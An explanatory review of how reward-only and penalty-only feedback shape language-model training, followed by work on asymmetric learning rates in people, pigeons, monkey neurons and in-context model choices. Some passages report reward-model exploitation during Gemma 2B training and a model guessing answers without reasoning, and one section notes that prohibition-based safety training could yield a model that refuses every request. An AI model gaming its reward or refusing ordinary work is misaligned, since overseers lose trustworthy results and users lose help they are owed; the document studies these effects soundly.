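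With complete labels and unlimited samples from the current model, penalizing every mistake is the same as rewarding every success. Real training runs differ because they use only a handful of samples per problem, take several steps on each batch, clip the updates and average over tokens. The effect of a small sample is easiest to see on problems that the model always solves or always fails, where the exact gradient is zero.

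Suppose a problem has two valid solutions, each with probability 0.50, and the model writes the first. Positive-only training with a step size of 1 raises that solution's probability to 0.73, so the model will probably write it again and earn another reward. As this repeats, the model loses variety by settling on whichever solution chance favored, even though both are correct. Negative-only training makes no update here because neither solution is wrong. If both solutions are wrong, positive-only training has nothing to reward, while negative-only training lowers the probability of whichever one the model writes from 0.50 to 0.27. The model then probably writes the other and is penalized again, which keeps the two solutions balanced. But when there are thousands of possible tokens, repeated penalties without any correct responses can shift probability towards nonsensical text.

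This reasoning fits the loss of variety under positive-only training. It may also explain the late decline under negative-only training, since after hundreds of steps, more of the remaining mistakes are on problems the model cannot solve.

### Models that rarely succeed

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, using *DAPO* for the runs with both kinds of feedback. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either kind alone raised the training reward, but less than both together. Negative-only training matched *DAPO* at 32 attempts. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long chains of reasoning by imitating a stronger model, either kind alone made the reasoning worse, and the damage grew as training continued.

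The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed under both kinds of training. With rewards alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. With penalties alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues conclude that the benefit Zhu and colleagues found is limited to certain models.

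They also varied the penalties token by token on the model's own samples. Entropy rose when they increased the penalties on the most probable fifth of tokens in wrong responses, and fell when they increased them on the least probable fifth. The squeezing effect predicts both results. So negative-only training preserves variety when the penalties fall mainly on likely tokens, but not under all conditions.

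Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on when penalties suffice. In *Mirage or Method?*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on logic puzzles for 300 steps. SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles that neither model could solve at the start, and Operation is a set of exercises with newly defined arithmetic symbols.

| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Positive-only | Negative-only |
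|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 35.7% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Training on only rewarded or only penalized responses worked about equally well when the model had some skill at the task, but when it had almost none, only training on rewarded responses improved it. Negative-only training kept entropy high on the logic puzzles too, but the variety didn't help because nearly all the alternatives were wrong.

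Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how well a model's abilities match the task. They class Llama as a poor match for mathematics, yet penalties worked as well as rewards there. The prior explains this result better, because a model that already solves a third of the problems can shift probability to correct answers when wrong ones are penalized.

Memorized test problems are another possible explanation for the success of penalties. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But negative-only training also improved Llama's score on the Operation exercises, which Llama showed no sign of having memorized.

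Wu and colleagues' method also favours rewarded responses on hard problems. They kept *DAPO*'s normalized advantages, which give the correct and the wrong responses in a group the same total weight. With large groups sampled from the current model and no clipping, the average negative-only update points in the same direction as the positive-only one but is p/(1 − p) times as long, where p is the share of correct responses. The ratio is one ninth when a tenth of the responses are correct and nine when nine tenths are. AdamW may enlarge a small average gradient, but it also enlarges the noise. Part of the failure on SynLogic may therefore come from this normalization.

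On a difficult task, training only on rewarded responses can work worse than training on both rewarded and penalized ones. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a system that trains on a single response per prompt, sometimes several model updates after the response was generated. In one experiment, the system trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a software tool. With both kinds of feedback, the model averaged 36.2% accuracy and 3.3 tool calls per problem. With rewards alone, it averaged 9.8% accuracy and stopped calling the tool. One plausible reason is that training reinforced early successes without the tool, while nothing penalized the failures.

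### Wrong answers that are nearly right

The prior can only help if a penalty doesn't also make the correct answer less likely. Deng and colleagues found that penalizing nearly correct responses holds back the probability of correct ones. In their example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. One response listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token in that response, including the correct list.

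Their remedy selects which tokens to penalize less by comparing the model's internal representations of wrong and correct responses. In the primes example, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the remedy raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO.

Training without penalties did slightly worse than GRPO, which uses both rewards and penalties. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy rose from 19.1% to 39.8% with rewards alone and to 41.1% with GRPO. About half of that 1.3-point difference comes from one of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. Rewards alone therefore produced nearly all the improvement in first-attempt accuracy, though the team did not measure whether they reduced the variety of responses.

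In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on wrong answers. Their method, Likra, scores each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Increasing the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points of accuracy, while doubling the correct answers typically added less than one point to an ordinary fine-tuned model. Accuracy was 60.0% before training, and training on all the data raised it to 66.3% with correct answers alone and 81.2% with Likra. Likra performed about as well when the original model replaced the copy trained on correct answers. The paper also found that near-misses were the most useful wrong answers.

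Plausible wrong answers to the same question helped most, but even unrelated sentences from another test brought accuracy to about 70%. Hamdan and Yuret infer that the model already had the knowledge, since a hundred wrong answers could hardly have taught it. This inference is consistent with the role of the prior in the mathematics experiments.

Likra gives little evidence about penalties as training steps, though. The second copy learns wrong answers through ordinary positive updates, and the subtraction happens only at test time, so no update lowers the probability of a labelled response. Training on wrong options may also teach the copy what a typical wrong option looks like, which would help on a test whose wrong options come from the same source, but much less when a model has to write its own answer.

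### Controlling where the probability goes

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, developed a method at Google DeepMind that can train on accepted responses, rejected responses or both. It maximizes

α · mean log π(accepted) − (1 − α) · mean log π(rejected) − β · KL(π_ref, π)

Training uses only accepted responses when α = 1 and only rejected ones when α = 0. The last term penalizes the policy for losing probability on anything the reference model tends to write, so in effect it rewards all of those responses.

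If the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and every rejected response is A, then with α = 0 and β = 2 the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. With β = 1.67, A's probability falls to about zero, and B and C get 0.75 and 0.25. In both cases, B and C keep the three-to-one ratio they had under the reference. With a smaller β, the penalty on A outweighs the term that keeps the policy close to the reference, so A's log-probability falls without limit and no optimal policy exists.

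Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B with prompts from real chat conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model marked the best two as accepted and the rest as rejected. Positive-only training was stable at every β they tried, but negative-only training was stable only when β was high enough. Training on both kinds of response raised the reward fastest, but it also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest. The trained model's win rate against the original, as judged by GPT-4, then fell.

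The largest benefit from penalties came in a robot-stacking task. The data contained many bad episodes, and imitating all of it earned a reward of 24. Adding a term for accepted actions raised this to 26, adding one for rejected actions instead raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers had arranged the data to make the effect strong, with few good examples among those labelled. Penalties helped because they cancelled the imitation of bad episodes, while the imitation term supplied the behaviour to replace it.

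*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks in which failure is easier to verify than success. For example, a program that fails a unit test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. In one set of programming problems, 65% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests were incorrect. Rewarding every program that passes would therefore reinforce many incorrect ones.

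Their method, NOPO, is negative-only in the sense that it never directly raises the probability of a passing response. It applies NPO's fading penalty to each failing response and multiplies that penalty by the share of the group's responses that passed. If all 16 responses to a problem fail, the weight is zero, because there is no evidence that the model has a better answer available. With 12 failures and four passes, the weight is 0.25.

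The table gives pass@k for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. In the weighted mixture, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, correct responses have a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| Weighted mixture | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
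| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO greatly increased the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts, but it hardly improved accuracy on the first attempt, where GRPO gained 12 points. GRPO was much better for a user who reads only one answer. NOPO suits cases where something can pick the right answer out of many.

With 512 attempts per problem, the model trained with NOPO solved 40 problems that the untrained model had missed and failed on only two that the untrained model had solved. Xu and colleagues regard this as a real expansion of the model's abilities. The gains could also come from solutions that the untrained model could already produce, but only rarely. A solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts has a 10% chance of appearing in 512 attempts, and if penalties on other answers make it ten times as likely, that chance rises to 64%.

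The team trained and tested on the same problems in these runs, but computed the final scores with hidden tests not used in training. NOPO's gains carried over to new problems. After training on CodeContests, the average score with 16 attempts on three other sets of programming problems was 29.5% for NOPO, 23.3% for GRPO and 23.7% for the untrained model.

In a separate comparison, the team trained on another programming dataset and tested on three new ones. Plain negative-only training averaged 38.7%, NPO without the group weight 38.5%, and NOPO 41.4%, so the group weight raised the average more than the fading penalty did. Methods that relied mainly on penalties could become unstable in long runs, with entropy rising out of control, so the team kept the last checkpoint saved before that happened.

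### Unequal samples and unequal updates

Removing one kind of response also changes how many responses the model learns from. In the runs by Zhu and colleagues, each batch held 8,192 responses. If 63% were correct, as on the test problems before training, positive-only training used about 5,200 of them and negative-only training about 3,000. At 76% correct, the numbers are about 6,200 and 2,000. On SynLogic, almost every response was wrong at first, so negative-only training initially used far more responses than positive-only training.

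The number of samples cannot explain both results. On MATH, training on only penalized responses did as well as training on only rewarded ones, while using fewer responses. On SynLogic, training on only rewarded responses did better, while using far fewer. In each case, the rarer kind of response improved the model more per sample. The equality of the two losses predicts this, because if both sides produce the same average update, each response on the smaller side must contribute more.

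*R³L* (2026) puts more weight on the few successes when most attempts fail. Without the extra weight, success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, fell from 92.8% to 88.1%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.1% to 68.5%. The team attributes the drops to the many failures outweighing the few successes during training.

Update size is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that changes less keeps more of its original variety, so smaller updates could account for some of negative-only training's advantage in variety. Wang and colleagues removed one part of DPO's gradient without rescaling the rest, so the lower win rates they observed might come from a weaker update as well as from the missing feedback. Zhu and colleagues also used a small KL penalty in their PPO and GRPO runs but not in their one-sided runs.

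AdamW reduces the problem by rescaling each step. That may be why Tang and colleagues found that doubling the weight on rewards had about the same effect as halving the weight on penalties. They got the best validation results when rewards had half the weight of penalties. The problem is also less of a concern for the single-update test by Deng and colleagues. Correct answers gained more after the penalties were removed, whereas a smaller update alone would have made them gain less.

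Abdolmaleki and colleagues used equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses for Gemma 2B, but set β to 0 for positive-only training and 2 for negative-only training. None of these comparisons matched both the number of responses and the size of the update.

### The case for training by prohibition

In March 2026, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper by Cheng with no experiments of its own, used several of these results to argue that developers should train models mainly on what people reject. According to the paper, which response is better depends on the user, the context and many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can capture that judgement. A model trained on such comparisons learns surface features associated with approval, such as agreeing with the user. Prohibitions, by contrast, are separate rules that people can check one at a time. Each new prohibition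 rules out some responses without readmitting any that earlier ones excluded, until almost everything left is acceptable.

Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Cheng recommends prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, but accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback.

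When failures are easy to verify and successes are not, learning only from failures avoids rewarding undetected mistakes. Preferred responses in safety data can also be flawed. *Negating Negatives* (2024) reports that the preferred responses in a widely used dialogue dataset were only marginally less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some were toxic. Training on the preferred responses would reinforce that content, so its method learns only from responses that people rejected.

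*Negating Negatives* is the most relevant of the negative-only methods that Cheng cites, because it aims at harmlessness. But its loss compares the rejected responses with the policy's own distribution of responses rather than only penalizing them, so probability can shift from the rejected responses to others. The other evidence is less direct. The study by Zhu and colleagues concerns mathematics, and NPO concerns unlearning. KTO learns from both desirable and undesirable responses, and doubling the weight on the undesirable ones lowered its accuracy. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, also uses positive feedback, because the model imitates revised answers and learns from comparisons between responses.

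The mathematics result also depends on every response being either right or wrong, which means that a model that avoids all wrong answers must give a right one. Safety training usually lacks this property, because a model that avoids all harmful answers might give a helpful one, refuse a harmless request or write nonsense. A model that refused every request would break almost none of the prohibitions on Cheng's list, which covers malware, invented citations, private data and false statements. Penalties can make such a model less harmful, but its usefulness has to come from the prior, a KL term or rewards.

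Cheng's claim that prohibitions only ever shrink the set of allowed responses is true of a list of rules but not of gradient updates to a network, where every penalty makes some other response more likely. A model that has learned to avoid one response can become more likely to give it again when a different response is penalized. Prohibitions may also be less separate than Cheng's argument requires, since the same chemical instructions can be dangerous in one conversation and ordinary teaching in another.

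## Separate learning rates in humans and animals

Training a model on only rewards or only penalties isolates the effect of each. Psychologists usually give people and animals both kinds of feedback and infer from the subjects' choices how strongly they learned from each. These estimates are indirect, and researchers still disagree about how much of the measured difference is real.

### Estimating the two rates from choices

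The usual experiment is a two-armed bandit task, named after slot machines. A participant repeatedly chooses between two symbols and has to learn from experience which one, if either, pays out more often. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, used some pairs in which both symbols paid out 50% of the time, some in which one paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and some in which the probabilities were 83% and 17% and were swapped after 12 trials.

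The researcher then calculates the probability of each choice. The delta rule with two rates gives the symbols' values, and with two options the softmax gives the probability of choosing A over B as σ(β(Q_A − Q_B)). Multiplying the probabilities of all the participant's choices gives the likelihood of the whole sequence. A computer searches for the α+, α− and β that maximize this likelihood.

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both values start at 0.5, and β = 5. A participant chooses A and wins, chooses A again and loses, and then makes a third choice. The first choice has a probability of 0.5 whatever the rates are.

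| Rates | Probability that the second choice is A | Probability that the third choice is A | Likelihood of A, A, A | Likelihood of A, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α+ = 0.3, α− = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| α+ = 0.1, α− = 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If the participant stays with A after the loss, the larger α+ fits twice as well, while the larger α− fits better if the participant switches to B. Researchers estimate the learning rates by combining such differences over a few hundred trials. The evidence for a large α+ therefore comes mostly from people staying with an option after a loss.

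Researchers usually also compare models by a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a better fit and penalizes each extra parameter. They also simulate participants with known learning rates and test whether fitting the model recovers those rates. Palminteri and colleagues found correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 between the true and recovered parameters. But this test assumes that the fitted model generated the data, so it cannot detect errors caused by a process the model leaves out.

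### A bias towards outcomes that confirm a choice

Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) reported that α+ was larger than α− when people saw only the outcome of the option they had chosen. Palminteri and colleagues found the same in their first experiment, with 20 adults (p = 0.03, meaning that equal rates would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). Individuals varied widely. When the researchers split the group at the median, the ratio (α+ − α−)/(α+ + α−) averaged 0.76 in one half, which corresponds to an α+ about seven times as large as α−, and 0.11 in the other, which corresponds to an α+ a quarter larger than α−.

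In the second experiment, another 20 people also saw what the other symbol would have paid. For the chosen symbol, α+ was larger than α−, but for the unchosen one it was smaller. People learned most when their own choice won or the alternative lost, the two outcomes that confirm the choice. If good news simply counted for more than bad news, α+ should have been larger for both symbols.

A model with two rates, one for confirming and one for disconfirming outcomes, had the lowest (best) BIC, at 155.0. A model with all four rates scored 162.0, one with a single rate 179.1, and one with separate rates for good and bad news 180.7. Suppose the confirming rate is 0.3, the disconfirming rate is 0.1, and both symbols start with a value of 0.5. If the chosen symbol wins and the other loses, their values move to 0.65 and 0.35, so the chosen symbol is ahead by 0.30. If the chosen symbol loses and the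 other wins, their values move to 0.45 and 0.55, so the chosen symbol is behind by 0.10.

The bias also seems to require free choice. The post *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, on the forum LessWrong, includes an abstract describing four experiments in which people showed the bias when they chose freely but not when the task dictated their choice. Whether they chose by pressing a key or by withholding a press made no difference.

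DPO also gives feedback on two options at once, but it has no counterpart to this bias because it weights a pair more heavily when the policy ranks the two responses wrongly.

### Tasks in which bad outcomes count for more

Niv and colleagues (2012) found the opposite asymmetry. In their task, a sure symbol always paid 20 cents, and a risky one paid either 40 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Participants learned these payoffs only from experience. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* reports that a model with two learning rates predicted their choices better than either a single-rate model or one in which the value of money is non-linear. People with a larger α− tended to avoid the risky symbol, and people with a larger α+ tended to seek it.

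The delta rule explains why. The risky symbol's value Q stops drifting when the average rise after 40 cents, α+(40 − Q), equals the average fall after nothing, α−Q. This gives

Q = 40α+/(α+ + α−)

With equal rates, Q settles around 20 cents, the same as the sure symbol's value. If α− is three times α+, Q settles around 10 cents, and if α+ is three times α−, around 30. Unequal learning can therefore lead a person to avoid a gamble even without a separate dislike of risk.

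In other tasks, neither learning rate is consistently larger. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024) had people alternate at random between two virtual casinos. In one, the better slot machine stayed the same throughout a block, while in the other it switched every 16 to 24 trials. Models with separate α+ and α− fitted best in the first two experiments, which had 36 and 51 people. In the first experiment, the average α+ and α− were still close, because some people had a larger α+ and others a larger α−.

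Participants used higher learning rates in the changing casino, and simulations showed that higher rates, especially a higher α−, were useful there. A learner with a low α− earns more when the better machine never changes, because a loss from that machine is usually bad luck. But if the machines swap, a run of losses is the first sign of the change, and a learner with a high α− adapts sooner.

Xia and colleagues gave people aged 8 to 30 a butterfly task with fixed probabilities. Among the 264 people analyzed, the learning rate for losses, α−, was so close to zero that the team could not estimate it reliably, and they based their conclusions on a model that learns only from wins. The learning rate in that model rose with age, but the team warn that findings about how such rates develop vary widely between tasks.

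### Habit can pass for a positivity bias

In the three-choice example, the participant stayed with A after a loss, which suggested a large α+. But people also repeat choices out of habit, whatever the outcome, which psychologists call perseverance or perseveration. Katahira (2018) showed with simulated data that if the fitted model leaves out habit, the repetition appears as a difference between the learning rates.

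To allow for habit, Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, gave each option a choice trace C. On every trial, the chosen option's trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1 and the other's moves the same fraction towards 0. The probability of choosing A is then

σ(β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B))

where φ is the strength of the habit. Take equal learning rates of 0.2, traces that start at zero, τ = 0.5 and φ = 1. The likelihood of A, A, A is now 0.24, higher than the 0.21 from the model with a positivity bias. A learner with no bias at all explains the sequence slightly better.

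Palminteri and colleagues had tested a habit model, which fitted worse than their own (BIC 165.2 against 155.0). But the habit model included only the most recent choice, equivalent to setting τ = 1. Sugawara and Katahira repeated the task online with 143 people and reanalysed the data from Palminteri and colleagues and from Niv and colleagues. The table gives the p-value for unequal learning rates or, where people saw both outcomes, for the confirmation pattern.

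| Data | No habit | Habit from the latest choice only | Gradual habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, chosen outcome only | <0.001 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Online, both outcomes | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.36 |
| Palminteri, chosen outcome only | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Palminteri, both outcomes | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.03 |
| Niv (larger α−) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Adding gradual habit to the model eliminated the positivity bias in the online data and in Palminteri's first experiment, but a weaker confirmation pattern remained in his second. Each of Palminteri's experiments had 20 people, so low statistical power could explain the missing bias in his data, but it does not explain the online result well. The larger α− in Niv's data barely changed, and estimated habit was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that forced choices in Niv's task may have interrupted habits. *Choice perseverance underlies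 pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* also found that habit, rather than unequal learning, explained why people kept choosing an avatar that rarely responded well.

The researchers who had reported the bias replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). They fitted models with and without gradual habit to data from nine experiments, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Including habit significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias still differed from zero in most of the experiments and in the pooled data.

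Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, found that a model with both habit and unequal learning rates does not separate the two correctly, contrary to the assumption behind that reply. They fitted each participant's choices with a model that had habit but equal learning rates, then used the fitted parameters to simulate participants who, by construction, had no learning bias. When they fitted the combined model to the simulated choices, a spurious confirmation bias appeared in nearly all of the ten experiments they examined.

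One cause is a shortage of data. These experiments typically give each person 200 to 400 trials, but in simulations of one common design the spurious bias remained detectable up to about 7,000 trials. The other cause is a standard fitting method that pulls the habit parameter towards zero unless the data strongly support a different value. Repetition that the reduced parameter doesn't capture then inflates the estimated difference between the learning rates. With this method, cleanly separating habit from unequal learning rates would take roughly 100,000 trials.

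Vidal-Perez and colleagues compared the measured bias with the bias that habit alone would produce, instead of with zero. They simulated 1,001 unbiased datasets for each participant, fitted them all without the pull towards zero, and drew random samples to find how large a group's average spurious bias could be. By this standard, five of the ten experiments showed a real difference between the rates, including both of Lefebvre's experiments and Palminteri's second, but not Palminteri's first or the online data. When they divided the difference by the sum of the rates, four experiments met the standard, and only three met it on both measures. Pooled over all ten experiments, the bias was still clearly larger than habit could explain, with a difference of about 0.1 between the two rates.

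This is the best evidence so far that the bias is real, and also that it is smaller and less reliable than the early studies implied. However, the test covers only one rival explanation, because its unbiased learners have habits but none of the other human traits that the model leaves out.

### Starting expectations and changing rates

Equal learning rates can look unequal if a model has the wrong starting value, meaning what a person expects before the first trial. Researchers often set this value to zero or to the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a participant really starts at 0.17 and learns at a rate of 0.2 from both wins and losses. A first win raises the value by 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.166, and a first loss lowers it by 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034. In a model that starts at 0.5, the error is 0.5 in size either way. Matching the participant's changes then requires a rate of 0.33 for wins (α+)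 and 0.07 for losses (α−), which looks like a strong positivity bias.

Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, tested this on people who chose between options to win money or to avoid losing it. In the first experiment, with 27 people, α+ and α− did not differ significantly when the starting value was fixed halfway between the two possible outcomes. When the team instead estimated each person's starting value from the data, α− was clearly larger than α+ for both gains and losses. The estimated starting values were pessimistic, averaging 0.17 for gains on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, with 30 people and payoff probabilities that drifted over time, α− was again larger, including in a condition that mixed gains with losses.

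The models that Ni and colleagues compared had no habit term. Leaving out habit normally exaggerates α+, so it cannot easily explain a larger α−, but it may have affected the estimates of people's initial expectations. People who start with low expectations stay with the first option that rewards them, because they still expect little from the untried one. Habit has much the same effect, so some of the apparent pessimism may be habit instead.

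Learning rates may also change during a task, and allowing for this removed the positivity bias in *Learning From Success or Failure*. The data came from 113 students who made 100 choices among four decks of cards, two of which lost money in the long run. One model kept the learning rates fixed, while the other moved the learning rate towards the size of the latest prediction error after each trial. The result weakens the case for a positivity bias in this task because both models already had a term for repetition, but it doesn't settle the question because neither model was better for every student. In the fixed-rate model, a stronger positivity bias went with lower winnings. The losing decks paid larger sums between their heavy losses, which would tempt anyone who learned mainly from gains.

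Some data cannot reveal an asymmetry even when one exists. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (August 2026), Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues examined models of how people's mood ratings respond to a series of good and bad outcomes. In these models, mood is a baseline plus a running total of past feedback that fades with time. Some versions multiply good outcomes by a factor a, which gives good and bad outcomes unequal weight. The team simulated 200 people with 75 outcomes each and no noise in the ratings. Even when a version with unequal weights had generated the data, model comparison consistently selected the version with equal weights. With a realistic amount of noise, the correlation between the true and recovered values of a was below 0.40.

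The formula shows part of the problem. If a good outcome adds 1.5 and a bad one subtracts 1, these effects equal 0.25 + 1.25 and 0.25 − 1.25. The constant 0.25 builds up over the first trials and then acts like a higher baseline. Someone who weights good outcomes more will therefore give nearly the same ratings as someone who weights both equally but is more cheerful to begin with. This explanation is incomplete, because Carrillo and colleagues found that several factors interact. It also doesn't carry over directly to choices, because α+ and α− in the delta rule also determine how quickly old outcomes lose their influence. Still, it shows why researchers should test whether the data could reveal an asymmetry before inferring one from any fitted parameter.

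### Pigeons and monkey neurons

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics Learning Rate Bias in Pigeons*, let five hungry pigeons peck either of two keys, one of which delivered food 80% of the time and the other 20%. The researchers estimated α+ and α− separately in ten overlapping stretches of 200 trials. α− was larger at first, when the birds chose the better key about half the time, but α+ was larger by the end, when they chose it about 95% of the time.

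The shift might reflect a change in how the pigeons learned, but the early and late estimates each have another possible explanation. The model started the values at zero, so if the birds already expected some food, the early estimates of α− would be too high. The model also had no habit term, so it could have fitted habitual pecking with a large α+. A bird that pecks the same key 95% of the time must keep pecking it after most failures, and a large α+ produces the same pattern.

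Recordings from single neurons avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can fit the learning rates to firing instead of choices. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, studied monkeys that had to track four cues whose values changed every five to nine trials. They analysed 94 neurons whose firing followed prediction errors, all in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region involved in learning from outcomes. The best of four models gave each neuron its own α+ and α−, along with its own strength of response to positive and negative errors. The share α+/(α+ + α−) varied between neurons, and its values in the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.62.

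This variety may be useful. If a cue gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a neuron with a share of 0.75 settles on a prediction of 0.75, and one with a share of 0.25 settles on 0.25. In the theory of distributional reinforcement learning, a population of optimistic and pessimistic cells can represent the whole range of likely rewards, whereas a single rate for every cell would represent only the average. The monkey as a whole need not be biased, since the two kinds of cell can balance. In an earlier dataset, neurons that responded more strongly to positive errors also made more optimistic predictions, as the theory requires. Muller and colleagues found little sign of this pattern in the other regions they examined, perhaps because fewer cells there responded to prediction errors.

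### Why the direction depends on the task

When people choose freely, they probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that confirm their choice. Habit explains much of the original effect, but not all of it. The review *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* makes the broader claim that learning rates generally show the same positive asymmetry across contexts and species, but the evidence does not support a single direction for learning in general. In Niv's gambles, α− was larger even after the correction for habit, though with only 16 participants, and the experiments by Ni and colleagues point the same way.

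There is also no reason to expect one, because the more useful direction depends on how often rewards come. *Learning From Success or Failure* cites a proof that unequal rates can separate the values of two options better than equal ones. For an option that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the value settles on average at

Q = pα+/(pα+ + (1 − p)α−)

The table shows the resulting gap between two options that differ by ten percentage points. A larger gap makes the better option easier to pick.

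| Chance of reward | Equal rates | α+ three times α− | α− three times α+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

A larger α+ helps when rewards are rare, because each reward is then informative, while a larger α− helps when rewards are common, because the failures are then informative. People do not seem to exploit this. In the experiments with free and forced choices, their confirmation bias was about the same whether rewards were frequent or rare. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) accept that people have both the bias and the habit of repeating choices, and compare how useful each is.

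The reliability of the feedback matters too. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) told 204 people that some of the computer characters reporting their results would lie. One character always told the truth, one told it 75% of the time, and one half the time. The positivity bias, as a share of everything people learned from a character, was larger for the unreliable ones. Habit is an unlikely cause, since the characters took turns at random and the model accounted for habits that build up gradually. But people also learned less from the unreliable characters, and that alone can raise the share. For example, if good and bad reports have effects of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference of 0.2 is 20% of the total. If the effects shrink to 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is still 0.2 but is half of the total.

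## Separate learning rates in language models' choices within a prompt

Researchers have also given the psychologists' choice tasks to language models. The prompt lists the model's earlier choices and their outcomes, then asks for the next choice. The experimenter adds each new choice and its outcome to the list before asking again. The model's parameters don't change during the task, so any improvement comes from the text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. A learning rate fitted to these choices describes how strongly the listed outcomes affect the next choice.

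### A strong positivity bias in earlier models

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). The prompt described four casinos with two slot machines each. Each machine had a 25% or 75% chance of paying 50 cents and otherwise paid nothing. The model made 96 choices in each of 50 runs. The fitted learning rates averaged α+ = 0.87 and α− = 0.10, a wider gap than people showed on the same task. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, these rates would raise a machine's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.94 after one win, then lower it below 0.5 only after six losses in a row.

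Two other experiments also matched the human results. When the prompt also gave the outcome of the machine the model had not chosen, the bias reversed for that machine. When the list included another player's choices, a single rate described the model's learning from them, while the rates for its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) includes the casino task among seven psychology experiments for 35 language models. Its "optimism bias" is another name for the positivity bias. Of the seven well-known models compared in detail, all but Google's text-bison had a very strong bias.

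Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral across five tasks that showed the outcomes of all the options. With a neutral prompt, the learning rate averaged 0.49 for outcomes that confirmed a choice and 0.16 for outcomes that contradicted it. Rates this unequal can reverse the ranking of two options. Suppose one machine pays out 40% of the time and the model always chooses it over a worse one, while another pays out 60% of the time but the model always passes it over for a better one. The model's value estimates would settle on average at about 0.68 for the first machine and 0.32 for the second.

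None of these fits included a habit term, although habit can look like a positivity bias in human data. All three of Claude's results could be explained by a tendency to repeat its own choices. In the fits, this tendency would appear as a large α+ and a small α− for the chosen machine and the reverse for the other one. It would not affect how the model learned from someone else's choices. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could have produced the fitted rates.

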